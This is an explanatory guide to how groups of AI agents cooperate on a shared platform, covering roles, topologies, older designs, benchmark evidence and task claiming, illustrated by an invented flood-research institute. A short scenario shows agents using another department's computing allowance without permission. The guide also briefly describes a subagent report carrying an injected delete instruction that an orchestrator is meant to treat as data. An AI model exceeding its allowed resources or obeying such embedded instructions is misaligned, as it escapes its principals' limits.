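# How Groups of AI Agents Cooperate on a Shared Platform: Dividing Work, Sharing Discoveries and Deferring to People

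## What a shared platform of agents is

An AI agent is a language model that acts in a loop to carry out a task. It picks a tool, such as a web search or a code editor, uses it, reads the result and picks the next step. A shared platform is an environment in which several agents can read or change the same things, such as a codebase, forum, file store or task list. People set up such platforms to split large jobs, try several approaches at once and have one agent check another's work.

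Sharing a platform also creates problems that a lone agent does not have. Two agents can edit the same file. One agent can build on another's mistake. And if the agents work for more than one person, those people may want different things.

### Agents, principals and stakeholders

A principal is a person or organisation whose instructions an agent should follow. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, distinguishes principals from people whose interests the model should consider without taking instructions from them. If someone asks Claude to translate a conversation, that person is a principal and the other party is not, though Claude should still be honest and considerate towards both. A stakeholder is anyone whose interests the agents' work affects. Stakeholders can be principals, but on most platforms most of them are not.

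The operator is the principal who runs the platform and sets its rules. Anthropic uses the word a little differently, for the companies and individuals who reach its models through its API, usually to build a product. It calls those who then talk to the model users. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) calls roughly the same party as Anthropic's operator the "developer", and gives developers' messages more authority than users'. Some ranking is hard to avoid because, as OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* points out, instructions come from several sources and can conflict.

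Agents also instruct other agents. An orchestrator is an agent that splits a task, assigns the parts to other agents, called subagents, and combines their results. The orchestrator's own authority comes from people. Under Anthropic's rules, it acts as an operator or user towards its subagents and treats whatever they send back as information, not instructions. So if a subagent's report contains the line "now delete the old folder", the orchestrator should not delete the folder just because the report says to.

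An invented research institute that studies coastal flooding can serve as an example. It has three departments: Measurements looks after the tide gauges and their readings, Modelling runs the flood forecasts, and Public Advice writes reports for town councils. Eight agents work for all three departments on a platform with a file store, a forum and a task list. An operations manager runs the platform and decides which tools the agents have, how much computing time each department gets and which files no agent may change.

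The manager is the operator. The heads of the three departments are also principals, but they have less authority over the platform itself than she does. Residents of the harbour road are stakeholders. They cannot give the agents orders, but their cellars could flood if a forecast is wrong.

### The four parts of an agent system

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent system as S = (A, E, C, Ω), where A is the set of agents, E is the environment they share, C is the communication topology and Ω is the orchestration policy. The system is single-agent if A contains one agent and multi-agent if it contains more.

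Each agent in A has four components of its own: a reasoning policy, which is usually the language model; a set of tool calls it may make; an internal memory; and a decision function that turns the history so far into the next action. One turn of the loop looks like this, with h for the history, α for the action and o for the observation that comes back:

αₜ = π(hₜ), oₜ = E(αₜ), hₜ₊₁ = hₜ ⊕ (αₜ, oₜ)

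An agent's history starts with the task description. At each step, the agent chooses an action based on its history, the environment returns an observation, and the system adds both to the history. For example, an agent at the institute searches the file store for "harbour gauge", gets back a list of five files, and can use that list when it chooses its next step. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so the system cuts the history when it passes that limit. An agent late in a long job may therefore no longer see its early findings, which is one reason to record them outside the agent.

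At the institute, E is the file store, the forum, the task list and the computers that run the forecasts. C is the topology, or who can communicate with whom. Ω covers the rules for running the group: how to combine the agents' outputs, whether an orchestrator can override a subagent, whether memory lasts from one round of work to the next, and when to stop. The operations manager might decide that an orchestrator may reject a subagent's figures and that work ends after three rounds whatever the result.

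Kim and colleagues also distinguish communication, which is passing messages, from coordination, which is directing who does what. The two are distinct when an orchestrator coordinates by splitting the task and tracking its progress, and communication is the exchange of findings. They are harder to separate among equals, because agents that argue over a result are also deciding what the group does next.

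On a platform with common files, the actual C can be broader than the specified C. If the manager blocks all messages between two agents but lets both write to the same folder, either can still leave a note there for the other. Working out which agents can influence which others therefore requires looking at the environment as well as the message channels.

### Five arrangements

The same study compares five ways to connect the agents. In the table, k is the maximum number of steps per agent, n is the number of agents doing the work, r is the number of orchestrator rounds, and d is the number of peer debate rounds.

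| Arrangement | Who may send messages to whom | How the answer comes about | Calls to the model grow with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Nobody | One agent works through one loop | k |
| Independent agents | Each agent to a collecting step, none to each other | The collecting step joins the outputs | n × k |
| Central orchestrator | The orchestrator and each subagent | The orchestrator assigns, checks and combines | r × n × k |
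| Peers | Every agent and every other | The agents debate until they agree | d × n × k |
| Hybrid | The orchestrator and each subagent, plus some pairs of subagents | The orchestrator combines, after some direct exchange | r × n × k, plus the peer exchanges |

If all eight of the institute's agents worked on one job as peers, 28 pairs could exchange messages, compared with seven pairs if one agent orchestrated the other seven. If each agent took up to ten steps, a single agent would make at most ten calls to the model, eight independent agents would make 80, and eight peers debating for three rounds would make 240. These counts assume that every agent keeps its full ten steps. In their experiments, Kim and colleagues gave each agent in a group fewer steps than the lone agent, so that they could compare structures without differences in the total step budget affecting the results.

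The arrangements differ in where a mistake can be caught. A central orchestrator sees every result before it goes into the answer, so it can reject a bad one, but work also queues up there. Peers can correct each other, but they can also persuade each other of a wrong answer. In this study, nothing checks the work of independent agents, because the collecting step joins their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. This is a stricter meaning of "independent" than many people would assume, and it affects how to interpret the measured results, which ranged from large gains over a single agent to large losses, depending on the task.

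### Two older designs

Groups of cooperating programs are much older than language models. In lecture slides on cooperative problem solving, Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013) divide the work of such a group into task sharing (handing out the parts of a job) and result sharing (passing around partial results). An agent may well need to do both. A design from the 1970s shows how to share results through a common record, and one from 1980 shows how to share tasks by negotiation.

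**The blackboard.** Hearsay-II was a program at Carnegie-Mellon University that understood spoken questions about a collection of computer science abstracts. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, 1980) gives the full account. Speech is ambiguous at every level, from the sound to the sentence, and no one kind of knowledge can resolve the ambiguity. The designers therefore wrote separate specialist programs, thirteen of them in the September 1976 version. Each had a condition, which described when it could contribute, and an action, which made the contribution. The specialists read and wrote hypotheses on a shared record, the blackboard, rather than calling one another. Each hypothesis had a level (segment of sound, syllable, word, phrase), a position in time and a credibility rating.

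The paper traces how the system processes one spoken question, "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?", which lasts 2.25 seconds. A specialist cuts the sound into segments and posts them on the blackboard. The new segments meet the condition of the syllable specialist, which posts likely syllables. Those trigger the word specialist, which looks them up in a dictionary of 1,011 words and posts candidates, most of them wrong. Other specialists string words together, test the strings against a grammar, and predict what could come just before or after a phrase. Another re-rates each hypothesis as soon as it is created or changed, and one decides when to stop. The blackboard holds the state of the work, and new entries on it trigger the next specialist.

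At any moment, far more of Hearsay-II's specialists could act than the computer has time to run, so a control component chooses among them. A monitor detects changes to the blackboard and queues each specialist that a change might concern. A scheduler then estimates how much each waiting action would help and runs the most promising one. Erman and colleagues tested the scheduler by running the system without its ordering of actions. The share of words the system got wrong rose from 29 to 48 percent, and processing took more than twice as long. Those rates come from a version still in development, so the difference between them is more informative than either rate alone.

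The designers reported that the blackboard worked well between specialists but badly within them. When they tried to route a specialist's own intermediate steps through it, the attempt either failed or made the system intolerably slow. Cooperating specialists also didn't always beat a single well-built system. In 1976 a rival program, HARPY, which compiled all the knowledge into one large network and searched that, was faster and more accurate than Hearsay-II on the same test data. Erman and colleagues attributed this partly to HARPY's longer tuning, and expected its single network to struggle with tasks that needed more complex kinds of knowledge.

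A forum or file store where agents read each other's findings and add their own is a blackboard, now called a "shared store". Kim and colleagues warn that the old systems assumed structured messages, while today's agents write ordinary prose, so the design does not carry over directly. The scheduler in those systems could rank hypotheses because each one had a level, a time and a rating. A forum post has none of these unless the operator requires them, and many platforms may have a shared record but nothing that does the scheduler's job.

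*The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) addresses how to connect a machine that has a task with an idle machine suited to it, when the machines share no memory and can only send messages. For each task, one machine acts as manager and another as contractor. These roles are temporary, and a machine can be the manager for one task while it is a contractor for another.

Smith's example is a network of sensors that maps vehicle traffic. Machine 25 has processing power but no sensors, and it needs data from its area. It broadcasts an announcement with four fields: a short description of the task, the conditions a bidder must meet (it has a sensor and is in area A), the information a bid should contain (position, and the name and type of each sensor), and a deadline for bids. Sensor machines collect announcements and rank them by their distance from the managers, the machines that announce tasks.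 Each sensor machine sends a bid to the nearest manager just before that manager's deadline. Machine 42 lists three sensors in its bid, and machine 25 awards it the contract and specifies two of them.

The sensor machines and the manager choose each other by different criteria. The machines favor a nearby manager, while the manager selects machines that give it good coverage of its area and a mix of sensor types. Smith listed the ability to handle such differing viewpoints as one of the protocol's advantages.

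After the award, the contractor sends interim or final reports. It may split the task and become the manager of the subcontracts. The original manager can end the contract, which also ends any subcontracts. If a contractor fails, its manager can detect the failure and announce the task again. If nobody bids, the manager can ask why, and machines reply that they are busy, are ineligible or have ranked the task low. The manager has reason to wait if machines are busy or have ranked the task low, and to loosen the conditions if they are ineligible. If the manager already knows the right machine, it can award the task without bidding, and that machine may refuse with a reason.

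Smith developed this design in a simulation and called several of his choices tentative. He said it suits problems that break into fairly independent parts and need little global information. Task lists from which agents claim work are simplified descendants of the design, usually without the bidding.

### One request from start to finish

On Monday the head of Public Advice asks the institute's platform how many days a year the harbour road is likely to flood by 2035. A council wants a figure for its meeting on Friday.

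The manager has to decide whether this task needs several agents. One agent can clean the gauge readings while another collects records of past road closures, but the forecast cannot start until the readings are clean. She allows an orchestrator and three subagents, and leaves the other four agents on their existing jobs.

The orchestrator posts the parts on the task list. The work then has to be divided so that two agents do not clean the same readings and no part sits idle because the agent that claimed it has stalled. Next, the clean readings have to reach the forecasting agent, whether as a file, a message or a summary. A summary that does not say whether the heights are above mean sea level or above the harbour floor would ruin the forecast.

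On Tuesday the cleaning agent finds a maintenance note saying that a crew moved the gauge in 2019, and readings since then look 12 centimetres too high. Two of the other four agents are using the same gauge for modelling. They have no reason to ask about it, so the platform needs a way to get discoveries to agents that did not know they needed them.

The discovery may also be wrong. Perhaps someone in Measurements corrected the file years ago, in which case subtracting 12 centimetres again would make the road look safer than it is. A person or an agent has to check the claim against the original record before it is used in the forecast and two other projects.

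The head of Measurements sees the forum thread on Wednesday and writes that all agents must stop using the harbour gauge until her staff have inspected it. The agents on the Public Advice job now have an order from a principal who did not give them their task. They have to work out whether the message really comes from her, whether her authority covers their work, and what to do in the meantime. One option is to stop and ask the operations manager.

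Meanwhile the forecasting agent has used up Public Advice's computing time. It posts a request on the forum, and an agent working for Modelling runs the forecast using Modelling's allowance. The agents have helped each other, but no principal permitted the exchange, and the manager's limit no longer works.

By Thursday the departments openly want conflicting things. Public Advice wants its figure for the council, Measurements wants nothing published from a suspect gauge, and Modelling wants its computing time back. The residents of the harbour road would presumably prefer a correct figure to a prompt one, but nobody on the forum speaks for them. The agents can follow one department, look for a compromise such as a range with a warning, or ask the manager to decide.

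The report goes out on Friday with a range. A month later the council asks who decided to subtract the 12 centimetres. To answer, the institute needs a record of which agent made the change, on what evidence and under whose instruction, and it must already have decided which person is responsible for the change.

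## Deciding whether several agents will do better than one

Several agents can finish some jobs faster than one. A single agent takes its steps in order, so it has to search twenty archives one after another, while several agents can search them at once. Together they can also read more text, because each agent has its own limit on how much it can read. A subagent can read a hundred pages and pass on the half page that matters. An operator can also give agents different tools, instructions or models, so that each one specialises.

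Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a product in which a lead agent sends out subagents to search in parallel. On an internal test, a group with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents did 90.2 percent better than Opus 4 alone. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The group divided up the search and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed. Running subagents and tools in parallel also cut the time for complex questions by up to 90 percent.

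However, groups use far more tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Anthropic's single agents used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and its groups used about fifteen times as many, so a group used nearly four times as many as one agent. Anthropic thinks groups work mainly because they use enough tokens to solve the problem. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, token use alone explained 80 percent of the variation in performance. So an operator can't tell from the 90.2 percent gain whether a group would beat a single agent given the same number of tokens. Anthropic also measured the gain itself, on a private test of its own product.

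Agents use some of the extra tokens to message each other. If every agent can message every other, n agents form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, because each has n − 1 possible partners and halving the total avoids counting each pair twice. The institute's eight agents form 28 pairs, while eighty agents would form 3,160, about 113 times as many. If one of the eighty were an orchestrator and every message went through it, only 79 pairs would exchange messages, but the orchestrator would have to read everything the others sent.

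Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, works out the cost of all that reading. Suppose K agents debate for T rounds, and from the second round on each reads the others' latest messages. One debate then costs as many tokens as k separate attempts by a single agent:

k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

Here r is the share of an attempt's tokens that the model writes rather than reads. With eight agents, three rounds and r = 0.5, k is 80. The agents call the model only 24 times, but they read so much of each other's text that they use as many tokens as 80 independent attempts.

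When several agents divide a task, each sees its own part and depends on messages for the rest. A single agent has all its earlier steps in one history, at least until the system truncates it. Anthropic found groups a poor fit for jobs in which all agents need the same context or the parts depend heavily on one another. In mid-2025 it put most coding in that category.

### Five arrangements on six kinds of task

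Kim and colleagues tested their five arrangements on six benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with fixed scoring. They ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four of the benchmarks, and eight on the other two because Anthropic had withdrawn one model. This gave 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark. Each group had three working agents, plus an orchestrator if the arrangement called for one, and every arrangement had the same prompts and tools.

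The study also aimed to give every arrangement the same amount of computing, and reports an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. The match is looser than this average suggests, because a single agent could take at most ten steps, while three peers, each taking three steps in each of three rounds, could take 27 in total. In practice, single agents averaged 7.2 turns, an orchestrator with its subagents 27.7, and a hybrid 44.3.

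The table gives a single agent's average success rate and the percentage change in that rate when a group does the tasks instead. On the finance tasks, for example, success rose from 34.9 to 63.1 percent, a gain of 80.8 percent.

| Benchmark | Task | Single agent | Independent agents | Central orchestrator | Best group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Analyse companies | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | Orchestrator, +80.8% |
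| BrowseComp-Plus | Find facts on many websites | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | Peers, +9.2% |
| WorkBench | Office tasks such as email and calendars | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | Peers, +5.6% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line jobs | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% | Independent, +1.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix reported software faults | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% | Hybrid, −2.1% |
| PlanCraft | Make objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | Hybrid, −39.1% |

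On average, groups did 0.3 percent worse than single agents. But the difference depends so much on the task that this average doesn't help an operator choose between them.

The logs show that the two extremes differ in how much work could usefully be divided. To make a stone wall in PlanCraft, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone to the crafting grid and crafts the wall. When the work was split, an orchestrator gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third. Looking up the recipe takes a moment and every agent can already see the inventory, so only the third agent had substantial work to do. In the finance tasks, one agent could read news and regulation while another read company filings and a third studied operations. A single agent working through the same sources in order didn't study any of them in enough depth.

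Giving agents different models did not help much when Kim and colleagues tested it on BrowseComp-Plus. Compared with groups that used only the stronger model, mixed groups scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average under an orchestrator and 2 points higher when the agents worked as peers.

### What the equation can predict

Kim and colleagues then fitted an equation that predicts the success rate from the model's general ability, the number of tools and agents, the single agent's success rate, and measures of coordination such as the number of messages per turn. On configurations that they had left out of the fitting, it accounted for about 37 percent of the variation in success rates (R² = 0.373). A much simpler version, with only the model's ability and the numbers of tools and agents, reached an R² of 0.360. In January 2026, when the study covered four benchmarks, they had reported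 0.513 for the full equation, so the fit got worse as the tasks became more varied.

Yet the equation picked the best arrangement for 87 percent of the held-out configurations, compared with 20 percent for a random choice and 54 percent for a model based on ability alone. Choosing an arrangement only requires ranking the options in the right order. If the equation forecasts 50 percent for an orchestrator and 40 percent for a single agent, and the true figures are 70 and 60, both forecasts are 20 points too low, but the orchestrator is still the right choice.

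An operator whose tasks resemble one of the six benchmarks can therefore take the equation's ranking seriously, but should not promise a success rate based on it. For new kinds of task or newer models, even the ranking is doubtful. Kim and colleagues tested the equation on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash with BrowseComp-Plus. It predicted that the hybrid would come first with each model, scoring 56 percent. The hybrids scored between 39 and 44 percent, and an orchestrator or a group of peers did better with all three models.

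The study's best-known result is that groups stop being worthwhile once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 percent of the time. This makes some sense, because a group can add at most ten points to a 90 percent success rate, while coordination takes as much work as before. But the table only partly fits the rule. Peers did slightly better than the single agent on WorkBench, where the single agent scored well above 45 percent, and an orchestrator did worse than the single agent on Terminal-Bench, where the single agent scored well below 45 percent.

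The threshold is calculated by dividing 0.040 by 0.236, which gives 0.170, and converting the result back into a success rate. The first coefficient is the effect of adding agents. Its 95 percent interval runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the effect could easily be zero. The second is how much that effect shrinks as the single agent improves. It is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for similarity among results from the same benchmark.

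Comparing a group's gain with the single agent's score can also mislead, as Yang and Shi (2026) show in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* The gain is the group's score minus the single agent's, so a lucky run by the single agent raises its score and lowers the gain. The two therefore appear to move in opposite directions even when ability has no effect on the gain. Yang and Shi avoided this by judging each model's ability from its scores in other subject areas.

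They tested the 45 percent rule on customer service, with six models and about 7,950 simulated conversations about airlines, shops and telephone contracts. In the group, an orchestrator spoke to the customer, a second agent read and changed the database, and a third advised on company policy. The group could write up to four times as many tokens as a fairly long single-agent conversation used. Of the thirteen pairings of model and subject that passed the technical checks, the group did worse than the single agent in twelve and tied in one.

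Two of the twelve cases were clearly below 45 percent, where the rule predicts that a group will do better than a single agent. The group scored 13 points lower than the single agent in one and 22 points lower in the other. Without a token limit, the group matched the single agent in one of these cases, using 5.5 times as many tokens, and still scored ten points lower in the other.

Part of the trouble was that the orchestrator never saw the definitions of the database tools, which only the database agent had. The database agent carried out just 25 percent of the orchestrator's orders to change a record exactly as written, and 13 percent of the orders named a tool that didn't exist. In a small trial, showing the orchestrator the definitions raised that 25 percent to 72 percent, but Yang and Shi did not repeat the full experiment. Their results are therefore stronger evidence against this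 design than against groups of agents in general. They are still a reason not to use 45 percent as a cut-off, especially for conversations, where agents can do little in parallel.

### More agents or more computing

The extra calls that a group makes to the model can help even if the agents never communicate. For example, an operator can run one agent five times and take the most common answer. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's review of nine studies, groups beat a single attempt in 123 comparisons, but 53 of those showed no gain when the single agent could also make several attempts. On average, groups scored 4.2 points lower than baselines with repeated attempts or a matched budget.

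The paper reworks one of these studies as an example. Across 14 pairings of model and benchmark, a single attempt was right 67.0 percent of the time. A vote over five agents' initial answers was right 74.7 percent of the time, but after the agents debated for two rounds, the figure was 71.5 percent. The gain over a single attempt came from having five answers, and debating reduced it.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also gives a condition for when discussion can help. Let Y be the right answer, X_shared the material that every agent has, and X₁ to X_K the material that only one agent or another has. If

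I(Y; X₁, …, X_K | X_shared) = 0

then the private material adds no information about the answer beyond what everybody already has, and no discussion can add any either. Models make imperfect use of what they read, so talking may still improve an answer, but so may longer thinking or another attempt. Discussion has a special advantage only when agents hold different evidence, as when one has read the gauge's maintenance log and another the council's road closures.

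Most of the other tests that gave single agents and groups equal computing found similar results. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave single agents and groups the same number of thinking tokens on questions that require linking several facts, and the single agents matched or beat the groups. They expect groups to catch up when a single agent makes poor use of a long context or when the group can use more computing. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) compared one agent with a team of planner, executor and critic. With equal numbers of calls, the team led by 1.5 points, well within the range of chance, and even with two to three times the computing, the team only tied.

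Other evidence favors using several agents. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) found modest gains at similar levels of compute: voting over repeated attempts reached 68.7 percent, debate 70.0 percent, and a mixture of five models that build on each other's answers 71.4 percent. The benefit was more striking in *WybeCoder* (2026), which concerns programs that come with a proof of correctness. Its system divides each proof into smaller goals and shares progress among agents. Giving extra calls to this group worked better than starting a second, separate copy until the budget reached about 1,200 calls. For agents working in sequence, this was true only up to about 22 calls. Proofs are unusually well suited to being divided this way because a computer can check each piece.

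These accuracy scores don't measure how long the work takes. A group that is only as accurate as a single agent may still be the right choice if it can finish before Friday's council meeting and the single agent can't.

### Whether better models make groups unnecessary

If the next model can do the whole job alone, building a group may be wasted effort. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) supports this view. On business software, pairing a planner with an executor gave weaker models a modest advantage over a single agent, but with Claude Opus 4.6 the two setups were almost equally accurate and the single agent was cheaper. Anthropic also found that upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 produced a larger gain than doubling Sonnet 3.7's token budget.

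Kim and colleagues take the opposite view, that smarter models increase the need for groups. With the three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus, the best group beat the single agent by 6.7 percent for GPT-5.2, 38.9 percent for Gemini 3.0 Pro and 41.2 percent for Gemini 3.0 Flash. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit of groups because they use the best of four arrangements, chosen after the results were in. GPT-5.2 also gained the least, although its single agent was the strongest of the three. Yang and Shi tested whether the gain shrinks as models become more able, but their estimate was too uncertain to tell. Neither study includes the strongest models of late 2026.

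As models improve, a group of agents will probably stop having an advantage on any fixed task, because a single model will nearly always succeed alone. The advantage is more likely to last where the limit is time or the amount of reading, because a better model still takes its steps in order and can still read only so much at once. Operators also tend to give better models bigger jobs.

### A procedure for the operations manager

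The evidence favours starting with one agent and making the group earn its place.

1. Run one agent on about twenty examples of the task, and record its success rate, tokens and time. Anthropic began testing with about twenty questions. That is enough to reveal large effects, but in Kim and colleagues' twenty-task tests the success rates were uncertain by about 20 points either way. A measured 45 percent could really be 25 or 65.
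2. Read the logs of the failures. More agents can help if the first one ran out of time or room. If it misunderstood the task, copies of it will probably misunderstand it too.
3. List the parts of the task and mark each part that needs another's result. If most of them do, keep one agent.
4. Give the single agent the budget that the group would have, either as one longer run or as several attempts with a vote or a check, and compare the two on fresh examples.
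5. If the group is more accurate, or faster by enough to justify the cost, use the smallest one that works. Anthropic's prompts recommend one agent for a simple fact, two to four subagents for a direct comparison, and more than ten only for complex research with clearly divided work. Its early versions sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple question.

Suppose Public Advice wants a list of every flood since 1990 from the archives of 40 town councils. The manager tries one agent on 20 of the archives, and it produces a complete record for 7. The manager sees in the logs that the agent read the first archives carefully but skimmed the later ones as its history filled up. No archive depends on another, so the task can be divided among several agents.

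A fair comparison for the group here is the same agent run 40 times, once per council, with an empty history each time. This keeps the agent from running out of room in its context, without any messages between agents. If the 40 runs take two days in sequence and half a day when four subagents share them, the group is worth having for its speed. One orchestrator can hand out the councils and merge duplicates where neighbouring towns recorded the same storm, and the subagents have no reason to debate.

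Modelling, by contrast, wants to tune its forecast until it reproduces past storms. The agent changes a setting, runs the forecast, compares the result with the gauge and uses the difference to choose the next change. Working alone, it reproduces 12 of 20 storms closely enough for the department. Each step depends on the result of the one before, as in PlanCraft. If one agent chose the settings, another ran the forecast and a third compared the results, two of them would always be waiting, and each would have only the information the others passed on.

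The manager keeps one agent on this task. If 12 storms are too few, she can allow it more runs, or start three separate attempts from different settings and keep the one that best fits storms none of them used for tuning. The attempts can run at the same time and don't need to exchange messages, because she can compare their results with the gauge readings.

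## Dividing the work

The manager assigned an orchestrator and three subagents to the harbour-road request. Before they can start, someone has to divide the request into parts and decide who does each one. The agents then need a way to claim a part, to tell which parts must wait for others, and to combine their results.

### Cutting the task

Work is easiest to divide when no part depends on the results of another. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives the example of searching software for vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could exploit. An operator can assign each agent a different codebase, and an agent that misses a flaw doesn't affect the others' work. Building a large program is harder to divide. In a game, the combat code depends on how the map code records a character's position, so an agent that changes the map code can break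 another agent's combat code.

Each part of the work also has to be big enough to be worth giving to a separate agent. In Kim and colleagues' Minecraft tests, one agent's whole job was to look up a recipe, and the group did far worse than a single agent working alone.

An agent that takes one part of a job may know nothing about the rest, so it needs a written description of its part. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) write that a group's design must specify the form of each agent's inputs and outputs, as well as who decides, when agents wait for each other and how to combine their outputs. They cite Cemri and colleagues (2025), who studied more than 1,600 logs from groups of agents and traced 79 percent of failures to poor specification and coordination rather than to the limits of the models.

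For the harbour gauge, the orchestrator could write:

- Task: clean the harbour gauge readings.
- Input: the raw readings from 1990 to 2025, in the Measurements folder.
- Output: one file of hourly heights, in metres above mean sea level.
- Done when: every hour has a height or a marked gap, and the file lists every correction.
- Waits for: nothing.

The fourth line, the condition for calling the task done, is easy to leave out. Agent Rooms, a product for groups of agents, attaches such a condition to every task so that an agent can't call a task done just because it did some related work. Without one, the cleaning agent might stop after removing the obvious errors, and the forecasting agent would start from a partly cleaned file.

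### Who assigns the parts

An orchestrator can assign tasks as the work goes along. This suits jobs whose parts only become clear after someone has started, because the orchestrator can add or change tasks as results come back. Replit's *How the task board works* describes a coding product in which an agent breaks a large request into tasks and shows them to the user on a board. Only a limited number of tasks can be active at once, and the rest wait in a queue. The drawback is that every other agent depends on the orchestrator's understanding of the job.

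The operator can also fix each agent's role in advance, so that one always cleans data and another always runs forecasts. Fixed roles make it easy to limit what each agent can access. But they also leave agents idle, since a forecasting agent has nothing to do until the data is clean.

A third way is to post the tasks on a list and let the agents choose. An agent that finishes early takes another task. In Smith's contract net, a manager compared bids and picked the most suitable machine, but on a modern task list, the task usually goes to whichever agent asks first. Some lists combine free choice with roles. *Work Board and Workflows* documents a task tracker in which each task has a priority from 1 to 5 and a type, such as code, review or test, so that the operator can route each type to the right agents.

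Anthropic's search for software vulnerabilities gives some evidence about letting agents choose their own work. In one version, 45 agents with identical instructions searched 15 open-source projects. They chose where to look, discussed the work on a forum and reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which findings were valid and new. In the other, independent agents each searched a section of code that Anthropic had assigned. With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the agents that chose for themselves found 266 vulnerabilities and the independent agents found 21.

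But the first group used 27 million tokens, and the second only 6.5 million. About half of the 266 were outside the core directories that the independent agents were assigned to search. Within those directories, the two groups found roughly the same number per token. So free choice helped mainly by letting agents search places that the operator hadn't thought worth assigning. Together the two groups found 275 vulnerabilities, with only 12 in common, so an operator with the budget could reasonably run both.

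Anthropic tested roles and hierarchy on a job with more dependencies. It asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and each group shared a forum and a code repository. Every group worked for 12 hours. Anthropic ran the experiment with five models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview) and three prompts. The baseline prompt told the agents to form teams and work together. The second also named the teams to form, such as core programming, artistic direction and play testing. The third made one agent the chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it.

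The prompts made little difference to the games. All three led to bad ones, which didn't run at human speed and had interfaces players couldn't understand. Anthropic reports its coordination measures as averages over the three prompts, so each prompt's effect on coordination is unclear.

This is evidence against relying on a job title in a prompt. It is weaker evidence against hierarchy in general, because the chief executive's authority came only from the instructions. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the orchestrator's control was built into the system's structure, and it greatly improved results on finance tasks but greatly worsened them in Minecraft.

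Nechepurenko and Shuvalov compared five coordination schemes using the same model, tools and prompt template. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found no statistically significant difference between any two schemes on 100 forecasting questions. Each answer was only a probability, so the result provides little evidence about how the schemes compare on jobs that agents divide among themselves.

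The manager can therefore choose on practical grounds. Public Advice's search of 40 council archives suits a task list, because the parts are alike and any agent can do any of them. Only agents with permission from Measurements should correct gauge readings, so that work suits a fixed role. The harbour-road request suits an orchestrator, because what else needs doing will depend on the state of the readings.

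### Claiming a part

If agents choose tasks from a list, two of them may start the same one. A simple claim prevents that, but if the agent then crashes, the task stays locked. A lease solves this because it expires unless the agent renews it.

Vercel Board, an experimental message board for agents, uses leases. Vercel, which hosts websites and sells tools to developers, released it in November 2026. The board keeps the discussion and results of each task in one thread. In Vercel's example, a coding agent claims a bug, posts that the work might take 30 minutes, renews its lease and then marks the task complete with a link to the proposed fix.

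According to Le Fil IA's *Vercel lance un tableau expérimental pour coordonner les tâches* (2026), an agent's lease on a task lasts at most five minutes, after which the task returns to the queue unless the agent renews the lease. But the article is a machine-written summary of another outlet's report, and the agent in Vercel's example renews its lease for an hour, so five minutes may be the default rather than the maximum.

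Suppose the institute uses five-minute leases, and agents 3 and 5 both want to clean the gauge readings.

| Time | Event | Who holds the lease |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Both agents see that the task is open. Agent 3's claim arrives first. | Agent 3, until 10:05 |
| 10:00:01 | Agent 5's claim arrives and gets an error. Agent 5 claims the road closures instead. | Agent 3, until 10:05 |
| 10:04 | Agent 3 renews for another five minutes. | Agent 3, until 10:09 |
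| 10:06 | Agent 3 crashes. The task list doesn't change. | Agent 3, until 10:09 |
| 10:09 | The lease lapses and the task reopens. | Nobody |
| 10:11 | Agent 5 finishes the road closures and claims the gauge readings. | Agent 5, until 10:16 |
| 10:13 | Agent 3 restarts and tries to save its old results. The platform rejects them. | Agent 5, until 10:16 |

The first two rows work only if the platform checks that the task is open and records the new holder in a single atomic step, meaning one that no other request can interrupt. If these were separate steps, both agents could find the task open before the platform recorded either one as the holder.

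A lease alone doesn't handle the case in the last row. Agent 3 doesn't detect its own crash, so its late results could overwrite agent 5's newer ones. Resonate's *Tasks*, the specification of a system for handing work to programs, adds a version number that goes up each time a task returns to the queue. Agent 3 would have claimed version 1 and agent 5 version 2. If every save includes the version number, the platform can recognise agent 3's save as out of date.

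The length of the lease is a compromise. If a lease lasts L minutes and the agent renews it every r minutes, the task stays locked for between L − r and L minutes after a crash. A five-minute lease renewed every four minutes would keep the task locked for one to five minutes, while a one-hour lease could leave it idle for an hour. But a short lease can expire while a healthy agent waits for a 20-minute forecast to finish, and another agent would then start the same forecast.

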